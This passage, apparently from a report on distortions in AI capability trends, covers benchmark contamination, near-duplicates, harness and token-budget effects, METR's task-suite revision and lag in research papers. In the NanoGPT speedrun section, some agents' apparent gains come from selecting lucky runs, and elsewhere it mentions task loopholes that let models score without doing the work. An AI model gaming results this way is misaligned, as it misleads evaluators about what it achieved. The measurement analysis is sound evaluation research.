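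Some direct evidence suggests that contamination grows from one model version to the next. Following an earlier audit by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, Qin and colleagues gave two versions of Moonshot's Kimi model tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line, and checked whether the models stated hidden grading rules that the instructions didn't contain. Kimi K3 stated such rules on 1 of 63 tasks and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 9 of 63. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, K3 stated hidden rules on 6 of 66 tasks and K3.1 Pro on 34 of 66. On one task that asked for a four-part harmony, K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test would check.

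An automatic judge made these counts from one attempt per task, and they cover only one family of models. They also don't show how many tasks K3.1 Pro solved because it knew the rules. Still, such a large jump in exposure is a good reason to distrust the difference between the two versions' Terminal-Bench scores.

### Near-duplicates

Developers usually filter copies of test questions out of their training data, but the filters look mainly for matching text. To study what those filters miss, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). They looked for "semantic duplicates", examples that share the substance of a test question but not its wording. For instance, MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, includes a task to flatten a nested list, and the training data contains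 other code that does the same job with different names and a different method.

The search covered all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the much larger pretraining data. Software found the closest matches to each test question, and a language model judged which of them were duplicates. Every MBPP question had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the questions from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. The most effective standard filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and less than 1% of the MBPP duplicates.

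To measure the effect on scores, the researchers used MuSR, a set of reasoning problems with no duplicates in the data they had searched. They trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then trained them again with 500 of those examples replaced by near-duplicates of half the MuSR questions, four per question. That was in line with the rate they had estimated for MBPP questions in Olmo's data. The second version of each model scored 10 to 11 points higher than the first on the half of MuSR with no duplicates in the added data.

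This kind of gain doesn't fit the simple leak model, because the near-duplicates raised p for the whole test, not just the score on a memorised share of it. Removing the exposed questions therefore wouldn't have corrected the result. Scores on Wu and colleagues' unflagged problems could be inflated in the same way.

The size of the effect is uncertain. For Olmo, part of the difference arose because the version without duplicates got worse late in training. Near-duplicates of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, gave almost no benefit. Spiesberger and colleagues say that the gains mostly don't carry over to related tests. But Olmo scored close to chance on their related test for MuSR because it was so hard, so a gain might not have shown. Near-duplicates of MBPP did raise the score on HumanEval, the related programming test, from 55% to 67%, which looks more like learning to program than like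 a leak.

The researchers suspect that reasoning scores have risen partly because training sets, which have grown by a factor of thousands since 2020, contain more near-duplicates. This is plausible, but they measured one model's data at one time. Nobody has yet shown how the number of near-duplicates changed from one year's models to the next. An increase in near-duplicates is one possible explanation for the six anchor benchmarks that Zhu flagged.

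### Fresh versions of old tests

A more direct way to measure the effect of exposure is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 with GSM1k, a new counterpart to GSM8K, and found that some models scored lower on it. The models they tested are now several generations old.

A recent equivalent is MaxxBench, by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the programming benchmark DeepSWE. When Qin and colleagues ran both versions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops suggest that current models rely partly on familiarity with the original tasks, though the changes may instead have made the tasks harder. Testing a model trained before DeepSWE came out would help settle this, because familiarity with the tasks couldn't explain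 any drop in its score.

For a trend, how the drop changes with release date matters more than its size. If models from 2024 and 2026 both lose 15 points, the original test measured the gain correctly in percentage points. If the older model loses 5 points and the newer one loses 15, the original test overstated the gain by 10 points. Telling these cases apart requires models with well-separated release dates.

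The same limit applies to *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026). In its tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 tried to fill in hidden parts of test questions. All three succeeded much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated questions. This is good evidence that exposure is common among recent models, but not that it has increased.

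### METR's public and private tasks

METR can check whether its public tasks inflate its time horizons. Of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 suite, 34 have public descriptions and solutions, with a request not to train on them. In the note on modelling assumptions, Barry recalculated each model's horizon without those 34. Most of the 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, and some got longer. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, or about three-quarters of a doubling.

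If contamination caused that drop, it would have made recent progress look much too fast. But there are several reasons to doubt it:

- Almost the whole difference comes from RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks, all of them public. On four of these, Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0 and 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded between 86 and 100% of the time.
- The RE-Bench tasks ask a model to optimise something, such as the speed of a program. Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this kind of work on other tests too.
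- Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks.

The first point matters most because RE-Bench tasks are long and METR's suite has few long tasks. Removing several long successes therefore shortens the estimated horizon whether or not the model had seen the answers. Barry suspects the result reflects how much a few tasks can affect the horizon of a model near the suite's upper limit. That seems more likely than contamination, although Anthropic's statement covers deliberate training on the tasks better than stray copies or near-duplicates in web data.

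The small changes for other models suggest that verbatim leaks have done little to distort the long-run trend. They are weaker evidence against distortion from near-duplicates or from general practice on similar tasks. If developers train their models on many software tasks that resemble METR's, performance on private and public tasks will rise together, so comparing the two won't reveal the effect.

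### Practice on the type of task

Developers can also prepare a model for a test without using any of its questions, for example by including many multiple-choice questions in its training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this had contributed to newer models' scores. They took 56 base models, split them at November 2023, when developers had begun to describe such practices, and fitted

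accuracy = chance + α × max(0, log C − e) + θ × N

Here C is the computing power used in pretraining, e is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, and α is how fast they rise after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of a newer model over an older one trained with equal computing power. This advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

Next, they gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to 0.5 points on both tests, which was 7% of the original advantage on MMLU and 3% on GSM8K. These remaining differences were too small to distinguish from zero.

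Memorised questions are an unlikely explanation for the original gap. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, are usually scored by which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text. Newer models had an advantage of about 1 point or less in this format. When the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options, the advantage grew to 11 or 12 points. Having seen the questions should have helped in both formats. On MMLU, removing the lettered options almost eliminated the newer models' advantage. These models had apparently become better at answering multiple-choice questions, not more knowledgeable.

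Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also plotted the best scores at each level of computing power. After the extra training, the improvement in those scores since November 2023 was about six times smaller. This doesn't mean that AI progress was six times slower than it seemed, because an ordinary trend line plots the best models by date, and much of its rise comes from larger training runs, which the adjustment leaves in place. The study also covers only models of up to 70 billion parameters from before the reasoning models of late 2024.

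The extra training helped the older models a great deal and the newer ones little, which suggests that the newer ones already had most of the benefit. Practice on one format may therefore act like the single step described earlier, which distorts only trends that span it. But if developers prepare for each new kind of test as it becomes popular, practice could keep inflating the measured rate.

Whether any of this is an error depends on what the trend is supposed to measure. Gains on MMLU that come from skill with lettered options are fairly clearly an error, because the test is meant to measure knowledge. GSM8K is harder to judge, because a model that has practised on 600,000 mathematics problems, none of them from the test, may have become better at mathematics.

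Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the practice to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Altitude training gave runners an advantage, but the organisers didn't ban it, and athletes came to regard it as a good way to train. On this view, evaluators should give all models the same preparation before comparing them. This works for open models of moderate size, but evaluators usually can't train the leading commercial models themselves.

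Spiesberger and colleagues consider a stronger objection, that developers may not need models that generalise far beyond their training, because they could train on every common task until little of practical importance is unfamiliar. A forecaster predicting when AI will handle routine programming should then count the benefit of practice as real progress, as long as it carries over to routine programming outside the test. Less of it should count in a forecast about new scientific problems, because nobody can train a model on near-duplicates of a problem no one has solved.

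The same gain can therefore count as capability in one forecast and bias in another. If practice adds half a doubling a year to horizons on automatically marked software tasks, and nothing on less tidy work, then a measured doubling time of 6 months is correct for the automatically marked tasks. The true doubling time for the less tidy work is 8 months.

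## Changes in how hard evaluators try

A model that fails a task with a poor prompt, few tools and a small computing budget may complete it with better ones. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model could do and what the evaluator got out of it:

elicitation gap = best achievable performance − measured performance

If a model could complete tasks twice as long as its measured time horizon, the gap is one doubling. A gap that stays at one doubling is a level error. But if true horizons double every 7 months and the gap shrinks from two doublings to one over three years, because evaluators learn to use the models better, the measured doubling time is 5.9 months. If the gap widens from one doubling to two over the same period, the measured doubling time is 8.7 months. The gap can widen even when evaluators change nothing, because a budget that was ample for a 2023 model may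 run out when a 2026 model is halfway through its work.

Nobody directly observes the best performance a model can achieve, so Kwa and colleagues treated their time horizons as lower bounds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) notes that Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the harness for two of their models and less time on the rest. Uneven effort changes the slope of a trend line if the well-tuned models are near one end of it.

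### Three trends from the same models

The tools around a model improve as well as the model. Imagine two models released two years apart, each tested with the harness and budget of both years:

| Model | 2024 set-up | 2026 set-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | 30 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 2026 model | 4 hours | 8 hours |

These four horizons give three different rates of progress:

| Trend | Comparison | Doublings in two years | Doubling time |
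|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set-up | Both models with 2024 tools | 3.0 | 8.0 months |
| Best set-up of the day | Each model with the tools of its own year | 4.0 | 6.0 months |
| Today's tools | Both models with 2026 tools | 3.6 | 6.7 months |

All three trends are legitimate. The fixed-set-up trend shows how much the models have improved when tested with the old tools. The best-of-the-day trend shows how fast the combination of model and tools has improved, and the today's-tools trend shows how much a current user would lose by going back to the old model.

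Better harnesses cause errors in the fixed-set-up trend. An evaluator who records eight hours for the 2026 model credits the model with a doubling that came from the tools. In the best-of-the-day trend, that doubling is real progress, and an evaluator who keeps using the 2024 harness misses it. The today's-tools trend depends on which model the new tools help more. If the new tools had lengthened the 2024 model's horizon to two hours, that trend would show only two doublings.

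The split of the four doublings between model and tools also depends on which is upgraded first. If the model is upgraded first, it accounts for three doublings and the tools for one, compared with 3.6 and 0.4 if the tools are upgraded first.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) criticizes treating a single score as a property of the model, a measure of the field's progress and a guide to which agent to deploy. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends first deciding what to measure. Evaluators interested in the model should test it in several harnesses, while those interested in a deployed product can treat its harness as part of what they are measuring.

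Even for the best-of-the-day trend, some harness gains shouldn't count, because developers often improve a harness on the same tasks they later report results on. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) therefore splits such gains into detected overfitting to the test, extra compute and a remainder. The remainder is only an upper limit on the improvement that would carry over to other work.

### Why model and harness effects are hard to separate

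Evaluators nearly always test a new model with a recent harness, which is why the *CurveShift* researchers turned to a test without one. Write m for the model's release date and s for the date of its harness, and suppose that models contribute g doublings a year and harnesses k:

log₂ horizon = constant + g × m + k × s

If every harness is as new as its model, s equals m and the horizon grows by g + k doublings a year. The data determine only that sum. A measured rate of two doublings a year could be 1.5 from models and 0.5 from harnesses, or one from each, and testing more models in the same way won't reveal which. The same problem arises if harnesses always lag models by three months. Separating the two contributions requires testing old models in new harnesses and new models in old ones.

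Crossed tests become harder to run as models age. When METR updated its task suite and software in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the rest were no longer available, some had been far from the frontier, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to the software through which models call tools. METR had run two other models, including o1-preview, on the new tasks in the old software before they became unavailable. The early part of the long-run trend therefore still relies on results from old set-ups.

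An old harness can also put a new model at a disadvantage, because developers train models to work with particular tools. In *DCAS* (2026), a study of coding agents, every fine-tuned model did worse in at least one harness other than the one used in its training. A 2026 model may therefore score poorly in a 2023 harness for reasons that have little to do with ability, which makes a trend measured with a fixed set-up too flat.

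The main comparison in *When Agents Fail* (2026) crosses three models with four harnesses and six benchmarks, for a total of 35,472 scheduled attempts. But its models are all recent, so it can't show whether harnesses made more or less of a difference for earlier generations.

### METR's switch from Vivaria to Inspect

METR's January update replaced Vivaria, which it had built in 2023, with Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). To see what the switch did by itself, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both:

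| Model | Horizon in Vivaria | Horizon in Inspect | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −0.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +0.1 |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −0.1 |

A least-squares line through the Vivaria horizons, plotted against release dates, gives a doubling time of 122 days. The Inspect horizons give 105 days, so the same five models seem to improve 16% faster. Both estimates depend heavily on GPT-4o, the oldest model, and rise to 144 and 131 days without it.

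The difference in scores between Vivaria and Inspect may not be a real trend error. Of the five models METR compared, only GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria. Both are OpenAI models and the other three are Anthropic's, so Vivaria may have suited one company's models rather than older ones. When METR ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 on the new tasks in both frameworks, the horizons nearly matched, and o3's was slightly longer in Inspect (119 minutes against 116). METR attributes most of the changes in its published horizons to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

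That seems right, but over a window of only 18 months, changes mostly within METR's ordinary uncertainty moved the rate by a sixth.

### Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic and OpenAI put a lot of work into their own coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. If models perform better in these than in METR's general-purpose harnesses, METR's time horizons could fall further below the best achievable horizons as the products improve. Nikola Jurkovic tested this for METR in February 2026.

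METR mostly uses two harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. In Triframe, before each step, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The harness then carries out the highest-rated one. Jurkovic compared Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex. He then resampled the results many times to see which harness gave the longer horizon. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe but isn't statistically significant.

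This may be because the companies built these products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. A tight budget seems a less likely reason. When Jurkovic raised the limit for Claude Code from 8 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to 32 million, the preliminary horizon barely changed.

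Two recent models are too few to show a trend in the gap, but METR had also run smaller tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and none showed a major improvement. If the companies' harnesses had almost no advantage for models released throughout 2025, they can't have changed the slope of METR's trend line much in that year. The comparisons are imprecise, so an advantage of half a doubling could easily go undetected. Jurkovic also thought that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do better in Codex, but doubted that its horizon would be more than twice as long.

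In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with the ReAct scaffold than with Triframe, while GPT-5 did better with Triframe. METR had used the better scaffold for each model. That is the right choice for measuring the trend in the best performance available at each date, but not for measuring the trend under a fixed set-up.

The result doesn't hold on every test. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. On a success curve like METR's with β equal to 1, a gain of that size would lengthen the horizon by about half a doubling. If an evaluator switched harnesses this way in the middle of a one-year chart, the error in the slope would be about 0.8 doublings a year, according to the step formula.

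### Do better models depend less on the harness?

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in a plain harness and its score with the best elicitation methods available at the time. If this gap shrinks as models improve, a trend measured in one plain harness will be steeper than the trend in the best scores achievable at each date.

Coding results offer some support. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects SWE-bench scores for old and new Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6%, depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored from 73.2% to 77.6%. The spread also narrows in log-odds, from 0.83 to 0.24, so a ceiling effect doesn't fully explain the change. The gain between generations is 24 points with the best harness for each, but 44 points if the old model's score comes from its weakest harness.

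But the comparison is uneven, with six harnesses for the old model and three for the new ones. The lowest new score is from Opus 4, and the other two are from Opus 4.5. Anthropic also released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, and the survey's figures don't separate them, so some of the spread in the old scores may come from differences between the two versions.

In *HarnessX* (2026), an AI system rewrote harnesses to suit each model, and the weakest model usually gained the most. On ALFWorld, a test of household tasks described in text, Qwen3.5-9B improved by 44 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 11. On another test, where Qwen started at 93.5%, it gained one point and GPT-5.4 gained 14.5. The benefit seems to depend mainly on how much room for improvement a model has.

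Starace ran a more controlled comparison, with three harnesses and five models on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing, reading files and using tools. He predicted in advance that better models would be less sensitive to the harness. The table gives the difference between each Claude model's best and worst harness, leaving out attempts affected by a software fault:

| Model, weakest to strongest | Easier questions | Harder questions |
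|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

The prediction held on the easier questions but failed on the harder ones, where Opus went from 56% to 84%. Starace concludes that the gap isn't guaranteed to shrink as models improve. The 28-point gap is uncertain, because counting the faulty attempts as failures halves it to 14. One harness also had different web tools from the other two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the harness organises the work. The models were released around the same time, so they are a better guide to the effect of ability than to the effect of time.

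Differences in units may explain much of the apparent conflict in this evidence. A harness that adds the same amount of log-odds to every model adds fewer percentage points near the top of a test, so its effect seems to shrink as models approach the maximum score and grow again when evaluators move to a harder test. In percentage points, the direction of the trend error therefore depends on how hard the test is for the models. It's much less clear that the harness's effect shrinks when measured in log-odds or doublings.

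Over long periods, models probably still account for most of the trend. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that in Exgentic, Bandel and colleagues' comparison of five models and five agent designs on six benchmarks, the choice of model explained more of the variation than the choice of design. But between two neighbouring releases, a change of harness can easily affect scores more than the change of model does. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a model called Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness than in two others.

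Harnesses also change which tasks a model solves, which makes its best achievable performance harder to define. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, Opus 4.5 solved each task with at least one harness, and so did GPT-5.4. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gets these perfect scores by picking the best harness for each task after seeing the results. This selection benefits from luck, and no single harness necessarily solves every task.

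### Budgets that hold newer models back

Comparing models from different years on a fixed budget is fair for measuring a trend under a fixed set-up, but it can hide a growing share of what newer models can do.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested this at AISI. They took three generations each of Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, and ran them all in one simple harness with much larger budgets than usual. The average gain from the larger budget varied a lot between benchmarks:

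| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller token budgets, while the later models generally kept improving as the budget grew. A limit of one million tokens therefore understates the newer models' ability more and makes progress look too slow. This finding is based on only 12 problems. On the two software tests, the usual limits were already generous, which fits Jurkovic's result with 32 million tokens.

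On four of the six benchmarks in a task-by-task analysis, newer models used fewer tokens than older models on tasks they could solve. Newer models still benefit from large token budgets because they can also solve harder tasks, which take longer.

A limit on the number of attempts can instead make progress look too fast. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the average score from 42% to 61%. But the benefit tended to be smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks, and on FrontierMath three of the newest did worse with ten short attempts. Allowing only one attempt therefore understates older models' ability more, so progress looks faster than it would with ten. With only six models, these patterns are suggestive at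 best. Still, an evaluator can't assume that a restrictive test always understates progress, because the direction of the error depends on which resource the test restricts.

AISI's own trend for hacking tasks probably understates progress because of its token limit. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that the 80% time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. In earlier tests by AISI and the security company Irregular, newer models kept improving at higher token budgets, while older ones improved less. If lifting the limit added another half a doubling each year, the doubling time would be 3.9 months.

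AISI notes that its estimate is close to METR's 4.2 months for software. But METR gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 16 million, so the two estimates come from different set-ups as well as different tasks. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of what AISI's limit keeps it from measuring.

### Performance at every level of spending

McFadyen and colleagues recommend plotting performance over a wide range of budgets and comparing models at the same budget. A forecaster can then see whether the rate of progress depends on the budget, instead of relying on whichever limit the evaluator chose.

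In July 2026 METR proposed summarising such curves by an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. The agent is better value at smaller budgets and worse at larger ones. METR proposed this measure because its time horizon doesn't fully specify how much an AI agent may spend on a task. That matters little if further spending stops improving the agent's results well below the cost of human labour, but if the results keep improving, the time horizon depends on when the evaluator stops paying.

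METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. METR then gave agents more than $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR re-tested their final programs, because the agents had only selected lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

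The human cost is a rough estimate, but METR argues that the ratios between models' horizons may survive an error in it. To see why, suppose that human labour costs w dollars per 1% improvement, and that an agent that spends x dollars achieves an improvement of a × x^r per cent, with r below 1 because its returns diminish. The two are equal when

x = (a × w)^(1/(1 − r))

If r is 0.5 for every agent, doubling w makes every horizon four times longer, which is a level error on a logarithmic scale. But if newer agents have a higher r, because their returns diminish more slowly, the same doubling lengthens their horizons by more and causes a trend error. At an r of 0.75, for example, the horizon becomes 16 times longer.

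The measure has limits at both ends. A horizon of $0 has no logarithm, so the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 has no doubling time. Once an agent's returns diminish no faster than a person's, the two curves may never cross, in which case there is no horizon.

### Research papers that test old models

METR and AISI try to test the newest models. Most published studies of AI in medicine, law or education test older ones, so people who judge progress from those studies see it late.

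In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that tested language models. They measured the delay by comparing the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. For the 12,668 papers they could score, the median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or nine months of progress at the recent pace of about 14 points a year.

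The size of the gap is uncertain because few papers give the date of their tests. When a paper gave no date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the tests took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a one-year delay lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 scorable papers that give a date, the median is 3.52 points, or about three months. These papers may have been prepared with unusual care, so their median may not apply to the rest.

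The gap widened by 4.07 points for each year of publication (95% interval 3.75 to 4.45), which is the more important result for a trend. It widened under every publication delay tested, though a delay that grew over the years could distort that result.

If the best models gain 14 points a year and the gap between them and the models in published papers grows by four, the models in the papers gain only about ten. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, the horizon doubles every six months for the models in the papers and every 4.3 months for the best models. Someone who used the papers to judge the best AI would get both the level and the rate wrong. This mistake is easy to make because roughly half of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general instead of the particular model tested.

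The index gap covers only the choice of model. A paper may also test a good model badly, and readers usually can't tell. Of 524 full papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21% reported whether it was on. Only 5.6% of papers on models that can use tools reported whether the model had access to any. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how much poor set-ups might lower a score by taking a SWE-bench Verified result from 80.8% to 9.9% in nine steps. But six of the steps are estimates from other comparisons, and the three measured ones each change the model as well as the set-up. Isolating the effect of elicitation, as they set out to do, would take crossed tests that run each model with each set-up, and those are lacking.

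*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) finds a similar drift in the age of the models tested. Researchers moved to newer models at 56% of the pace needed to keep the gap constant. The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. If trials make up a growing share of the evidence on medical AI, the average tested model will get older, and progress will appear to slow even if every kind of study keeps its usual delay.

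## Changing task mixes and linking old tests to new ones

A change in the mix of tasks can lower a test's average score even when performance hasn't fallen on any kind of task, which statisticians call a composition effect. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and a fifth of the tasks are hard, so its average is 78%. Its successor still succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and now succeeds on 45% of the hard ones. But the evaluator has added hard tasks until they make up half the test, so the successor averages only 67.5%.

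Holding the mix fixed removes the effect, but the measured gain then depends on which mix the evaluator uses. On the old mix, the successor would have scored 81%, a gain of 3 points. On the new mix, the first model would have scored 60%, which makes the gain 7.5 points. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the successor improved only on hard tasks, which count for more in the new mix. The trend is distorted when evaluators score early models on one mix and later models on another. If the share of hard tasks rises by 10 points a year and models score 50 points lower on those tasks than on the rest, the changing mix alone lowers the average score by 5 points a year.

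Adding long tasks to a test lowers the average score but doesn't lower a time horizon in the same way. Replacing some tasks with others of the same length can still change the time horizon, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty for AI.

### METR's new task suite

In January 2026, METR replaced its first suite, Time Horizon 1.0, with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It also changed 53 tasks by revising the task, its human completion time or both. Most of the tasks it removed or changed had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model score without doing the work. The new suite also measures strong models more precisely. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

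METR's table of revisions has seven models with horizons on both suites. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −0.6 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +0.1 |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +0.4 |
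| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +0.1 |

The horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The harness change in the same update had a smaller effect, as described earlier. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6 even when METR ran the new tasks in the old harness.

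The trend got steeper because estimates for the old models fell and those for the recent ones rose. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. For models since 2024, it fell from 109 to 89. METR describes the first change as 20% faster progress, but that is roughly how much the doubling time shortened. The rate rose 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8 doublings per year.

The two rates describe mostly the same models on two sets of tasks, like the gains of 3 and 7.5 points in the example. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for choosing them, and it considers the better suite worth a slight change in what is measured. A forecaster can use either rate, but the difference between them doesn't show that AI sped up in January.

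The new doubling time is just inside the old one's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this interval shows how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but 155 of the 228 tasks in the new suite come from the old one. With so much overlap, the two estimates should have been closer than the interval suggests, so falling inside it is weaker evidence that they agree.

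The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes may partly explain this. GPT-4's horizon falls inside it. If a model does about equally well on three-minute and ten-minute tasks, changing a few tasks can greatly shift the length at which its success rate crosses 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, at about an hour, is past the flat stretch and barely moved.

### The long-run trend that stayed at 196 days

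The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days both before and after the revision. METR had not rerun the earliest models, so its new long-run trend joins the old horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to new horizons for later models. The unchanged doubling time therefore doesn't show that the long-run trend is independent of the tasks.

Those three reused points strongly influence the slope because they are so far from the others in time. In a rough calculation that combines the seven shared models in the table with the three early ones at their old values, the early models account for about 65% of the total squared spread in release dates. Switching to the new horizons adds about 0.55 doublings a year to the slope for the seven shared models alone, but only 0.05 when the early models are included.

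The long-run slope therefore could not have changed much. It was stable partly because a long window makes a slope less sensitive to changes in individual estimates, and partly because the early end of the line stayed where it was. If the new suite had also halved the horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the long-run doubling time would be closer to 180 days.

That may well not have happened, because GPT-2's horizon depends on a group of very short tasks, and all 73 new tasks came from a different collection, HCAST. But nobody has checked. Also, GPT-3.5 keeps its old horizon while the first GPT-4 gets its new one, which shrinks the gain between them by 0.6 doublings. METR notes that the new points fit a straight line slightly less well.

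### How little seven models can show

Costa fitted a line to seven systems with horizons on both suites, using the same method as for MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The slope on a logarithmic scale was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Each doubling on the old suite therefore corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, so a doubling time of 165 days on the old suite becomes 137 days on the new one.

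This is close to METR's 131 days but doesn't independently confirm it, because both calculations use mostly the same horizons. The seven pairs in the table above give a slope of 1.26, so Costa's data must differ slightly from METR's published table.

The interval excludes a slope of one, so a pure shift in level is unlikely. Leaving out any single system gives slopes between 1.126 and 1.275. Still, seven systems are too few to show much about the size of the departure. As with the MMLU link, a sample this small can reliably detect only a departure of about 25%. Detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 systems by Costa's calculation. An evaluator could therefore easily miss an error that matters to a forecast.

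The spread of the shared models matters as well as their number:

standard error of the slope ≈ typical scatter around the line / (√number of models × spread of old scores)

Doubling the spread helps as much as quadrupling the number of models. In METR's table, five of the seven models date from 2025 and the other two are both versions of GPT-4, so the line roughly connects two clusters. The slope through the five 2025 models alone is 1.03, which is almost a pure shift. As far as five noisy points can show, the suites give different amounts of progress between 2023 and 2025 but similar rates within 2025.

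Costa recommends planning the links in advance, with an anchor panel of systems spanning the old range of scores and several model families. One suggestion is to retest the same open-weight models every time, since anyone who has downloaded a model can keep running it after its developer moves on. In Costa's sample of 62 systems, all 26 that had a METR horizon were closed models. Their developers can withdraw them, as has already happened to some of the older models METR tested.

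### How economists change a survey

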